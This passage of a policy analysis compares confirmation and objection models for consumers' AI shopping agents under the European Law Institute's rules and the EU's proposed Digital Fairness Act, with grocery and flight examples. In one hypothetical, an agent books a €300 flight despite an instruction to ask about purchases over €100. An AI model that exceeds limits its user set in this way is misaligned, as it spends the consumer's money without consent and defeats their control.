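The better model depends on what happens when the consumer misses the message. Under confirmation, they can lose a purchase they wanted. Under objection, they can end up with one they didn't want. Let w be the chance that they want the contract, M the cost of missing a contract they want, and B the cost of getting one they don't. If people who see the message always answer correctly, the objection model is better when:

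w × M > (1 − w) × B

Suppose the household wants the groceries in 50 weeks out of 52. A missed order costs it €10 for a trip to the shop, and an unwanted order wastes the full €60. Each message the household misses then costs it about €9.60 on average under confirmation and €2.30 under objection, so the objection model is better.

For the flight, suppose the consumer is 70% likely to want this fare and the next-cheapest one costs €80 more. A missed message then costs an average of €56 under confirmation and €90 under objection, so confirmation is better.

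Most people wouldn't see the message within two minutes. The agent could then buy almost freely under the objection model and almost never under the confirmation model. The consumer would do better to decide beforehand, for example by allowing any direct flight on a certain date for up to €320. They can't count on cancelling later, because the EU's right of withdrawal doesn't cover flights.

Payment is another obstacle to the objection model, since a consumer can't authenticate a payment by staying silent. A supermarket the household uses every week could be exempt from the EU's authentication rules as a trusted payee, or could charge the card under an earlier permission. An airline the consumer has never used probably couldn't rely on either, so the consumer might have to respond within two minutes under either model.

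The objection model saves less effort than it seems to. The household has to respond only twice a year instead of 52 times, but it still has to check all 52 notices to avoid receiving the two orders it doesn't want.

### From human oversight to the consumer's control

Article 6 builds on principles the Institute published earlier. One of the drafters, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, wrote the Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022). Her 2025 slides list 12 principles for automated decisions. Principle 9 calls for human oversight, principle 10 for human review of significant decisions, and principle 12 for a risk-based approach.

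These principles cover automated decisions in general, including those a company's software makes about other people, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The bank's staff would usually oversee that kind of decision. Article 6 gives control to the consumer, who has no training in supervising software but knows what they wanted to buy.

Principles 10 and 12 also suggest treating the two purchases differently. Few people would call a weekly grocery order a significant decision, but buying a non-refundable ticket could be significant for a household with little money. A supplier following the risk-based principle could use the objection model for the groceries and confirmation for the flight. Requiring one model for every purchase would make the agent worse at handling one of the two.

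### The objections at the webinar

Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules went too far, by which he meant that overly rigid obligations could hold back innovation. He was speaking about the rules generally. His warning applies to article 6 most strongly if suppliers can't vary the model by type of purchase, or if consumers can't turn off the questions for things they buy every week.

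Sophia Tang's concern about fairness to traders applies more to article 22, which can release a consumer after a surprising purchase, than to article 6. If a consumer refuses before the contract forms, the trader loses a sale but hasn't shipped anything. Traders may benefit, because a customer who has confirmed an order will have more trouble disowning it. Traders would have a stronger complaint if agents routinely reserved seats or stock while waiting hours for an answer.

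The burden on suppliers, Tang's other concern, probably depends on their size. A large company can easily add a confirmation screen, but a small one may struggle to show the important terms from thousands of shops. The Institute says its rules adjust a business's obligations to its size.

Sørensen responded in general terms, stressing transparency, accountability and strong safeguards for consumers. She was also open to turning the rules into model contract terms. The European Law Institute's project with UNCITRAL on such terms runs until March 2027 and covers both consumer and business contracts, according to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. Contract terms are easier to adapt than legislation, which partly meets Staudenmayer's concern. But companies can choose whether to use them, and consumers can rarely negotiate.

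Christian Twigg-Flesner, another drafter, defends the rules in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* as innovative and as a template for UK consumer law. When the Institute published them, he acknowledged that they had been difficult to draft because it was uncertain what the technology could do. That uncertainty is a reason to avoid fixing one model for every kind of purchase.

### Three choices under the Digital Fairness Act

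The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add rules on matters such as manipulative design, subscriptions and AI agents.

According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a commentary by the Irish law firm William Fry, Article 26 applies to any trader that offers consumers software able to make contracts without human intervention. Such software includes independent shopping agents, retailers' own assistants, and programs that reorder household supplies unprompted, so the article would cover the grocery agent.

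When consumers first use such an agent, they must expressly choose one of three settings:

- The agent asks them to confirm every contract.
- It asks only about contracts that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
- It never asks.

Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes the last setting less clearly, as accepting selected contracts. But *The Digital Fairness Act*, a summary by the British industry body techUK, gives the same account as William Fry, that consumers could let agents enter contracts automatically.

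The Commission therefore gives the consumer a choice that the Institute's summary appears to leave with the supplier. None of the three settings provides an objection window. The household could choose the third setting for its groceries, but article 26 would not guarantee a day's notice before each order.

Consumers could waive confirmation under this proposal, but they could change the setting at any time and would keep their other consumer rights even if the agent never asked. Traders couldn't use contract terms or interface design to undermine these duties, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A provider that preselected "never ask" and hid the other settings would probably break this rule.

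When the agent does ask for confirmation, it must first present key information about the contract, so the value of the confirmation depends on which information counts as key. Article 27 makes that question more important because it would relax information duties when both sides use automated systems.

The second setting is a risk-based approach in which the consumer decides what is risky. It will work well only if the provider offers useful criteria. A price limit can miss cheap subscriptions, so a consumer might prefer to be asked about anything that renews or can't be cancelled, whatever it costs.

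Other parts of the proposal would help with subscriptions. A free trial could turn into a paid contract only after a reminder and the consumer's express agreement. Traders would have to send reminders about contracts that renew automatically, and consumers could end such a contract on a month's notice once it had been extended indefinitely. These protections are weaker if only the agent reads the reminders.

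Article 26 leaves out financial services, which is hard to reconcile with the Institute's principle on significant decisions. A consumer would have a right to choose whether an agent asks before it buys a kettle, but no such right when the agent takes out a loan. Existing EU rules let a consumer request to deal with a human instead of an online lender's chatbot, but don't require the consumer's own agent to check with the consumer before borrowing. The proposal also doesn't protect firms that use agents, because it covers only sales to consumers.

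### When the provider is paid

Under article 26(4)(b), the agent must ask the consumer when its provider receives a payment for proposing the contract or has any conflict of interest with the merchant, and it must disclose that payment or conflict. This applies even if the consumer has chosen never to be asked. PYMNTS's *EU Targets AI Shopping Agents in Digital Consumer Overhaul* also reports this rule.

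Suppose the agent finds two similar flights, one for €290 from an airline that pays the provider nothing and one for €300 from an airline that pays a commission. If the consumer has turned confirmation off, the agent can book the first flight without asking but must get the consumer's approval for the second. The provider has a reason to give up commissions, because customers who want an agent to work unsupervised will prefer one that can.

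This effect on providers may protect consumers more than the confirmation does. The consumer would learn that the airline pays the provider, but might still not see the €290 flight. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people barely noticed when a weaker agent got them worse deals. A provider that earned commissions from almost every shop would also ask its customers to confirm almost every purchase, and they might start approving without looking.

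The rule could also interrupt harmless purchases. William Fry points out that a retailer has an obvious interest in selling its own products, so its assistant might never be able to buy from its own catalogue without asking. On that reading, a household that used its supermarket's assistant would have to approve all 52 grocery orders, even though missing a message does it more harm when it must confirm orders than when it can object to them. If Amazon offered its auto-buy feature in the EU, the feature would also need the customer's approval before each purchase of Amazon's own goods.

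Parliament and the Council could narrow the rule to cases where the agent chooses the product or the seller. If the household has told the supermarket's assistant exactly which milk to buy, the supermarket's interest can't affect the choice of milk. It could still affect the price, so an exemption for such orders would also need a price limit.

### If the agent buys without asking

Suppose a consumer tells an agent to ask before buying anything over €100, and it books a €300 flight without asking. The agent's provider has probably broken article 26, a breach that would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements. Jones Day explains that these must harm consumers in at least two thirds of the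 member states, which together must have two thirds of the EU's population.

Consumers could also bring their own claims. Courts could order a company to disclose evidence of how an online practice was designed and how it works, which would help a consumer prove that the agent never asked. If the fault lay in another company's model, the provider might be able to recover its losses from that company.

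But the consumer might still have to pay for the ticket. William Fry notes that the proposal leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so this could differ among the 27 member states.

The EU could go further and release the consumer from the contract, as it does when a shop's order button doesn't make clear that the consumer must pay. But the airline can't control someone else's agent the way a shop controls its own button, so it would be fairer to keep the contract and make the agent's provider compensate the consumer. For consumers to be able to rely on that compensation, the Act would need to specify what the provider owes for a purchase it should have asked about.

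### Was existing law enough?

The Commission consulted the public on the Act until October 24, 2025. Automated contracting was one of four topics in its questions on digital contracts, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025).

DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer association, asked for the Act to clarify the legal meaning of "consent" and "automated contract", update the rules on unfair terms and adapt the burden of proof. A requirement of explicit consent could mean that consumers approve each contract or that they approve a mandate once. The Commission's proposal allows either, but requires approval of each contract when the provider has a conflict of interest.

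Industry groups opposed a new Act altogether. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, wanted better enforcement and EU guidance instead. CIPL (2025), a think tank on data policy, argued that existing laws covered the issues and that targeted changes would work better. It quoted the Commission's review of consumer law, which had found the existing rules "relevant and necessary". The Commission points out in its proposal that the same review also found gaps and legal uncertainty.

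The industry groups have a good case on manipulative websites, where several EU laws already overlap. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a think tank's report, also said the Act would have to deal with overlaps with sector-specific rules. Their case is weaker on AI agents, because better enforcement can't settle whether an agent's click counts as the consumer's acknowledgement of a duty to pay, and no general rule requires an agent's provider to offer a confirmation setting.

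A better argument against article 26 is that companies already offer such settings. ChatGPT Wallet asks consumers to confirm each purchase, and Walmart does so by default. But both companies could stop asking when competitors promise faster shopping. A legal right to choose would require little change from them now and would matter most if they stopped.

The Commission expects its proposals to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). That figure covers practices ranging from false claims of scarcity to subscription traps, so it doesn't measure the value of confirming an agent's purchases.

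The European Parliament and the Council must now agree on a text, and Jones Day reported on November 25 that they had no timetable. The Council's draft conclusions of February 2026 welcomed the plan for an Act but stressed the need to avoid "undue new bureaucracy". The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, so consumers would not have the new right until late 2028 even if the Act entered into force by the end of 2027.
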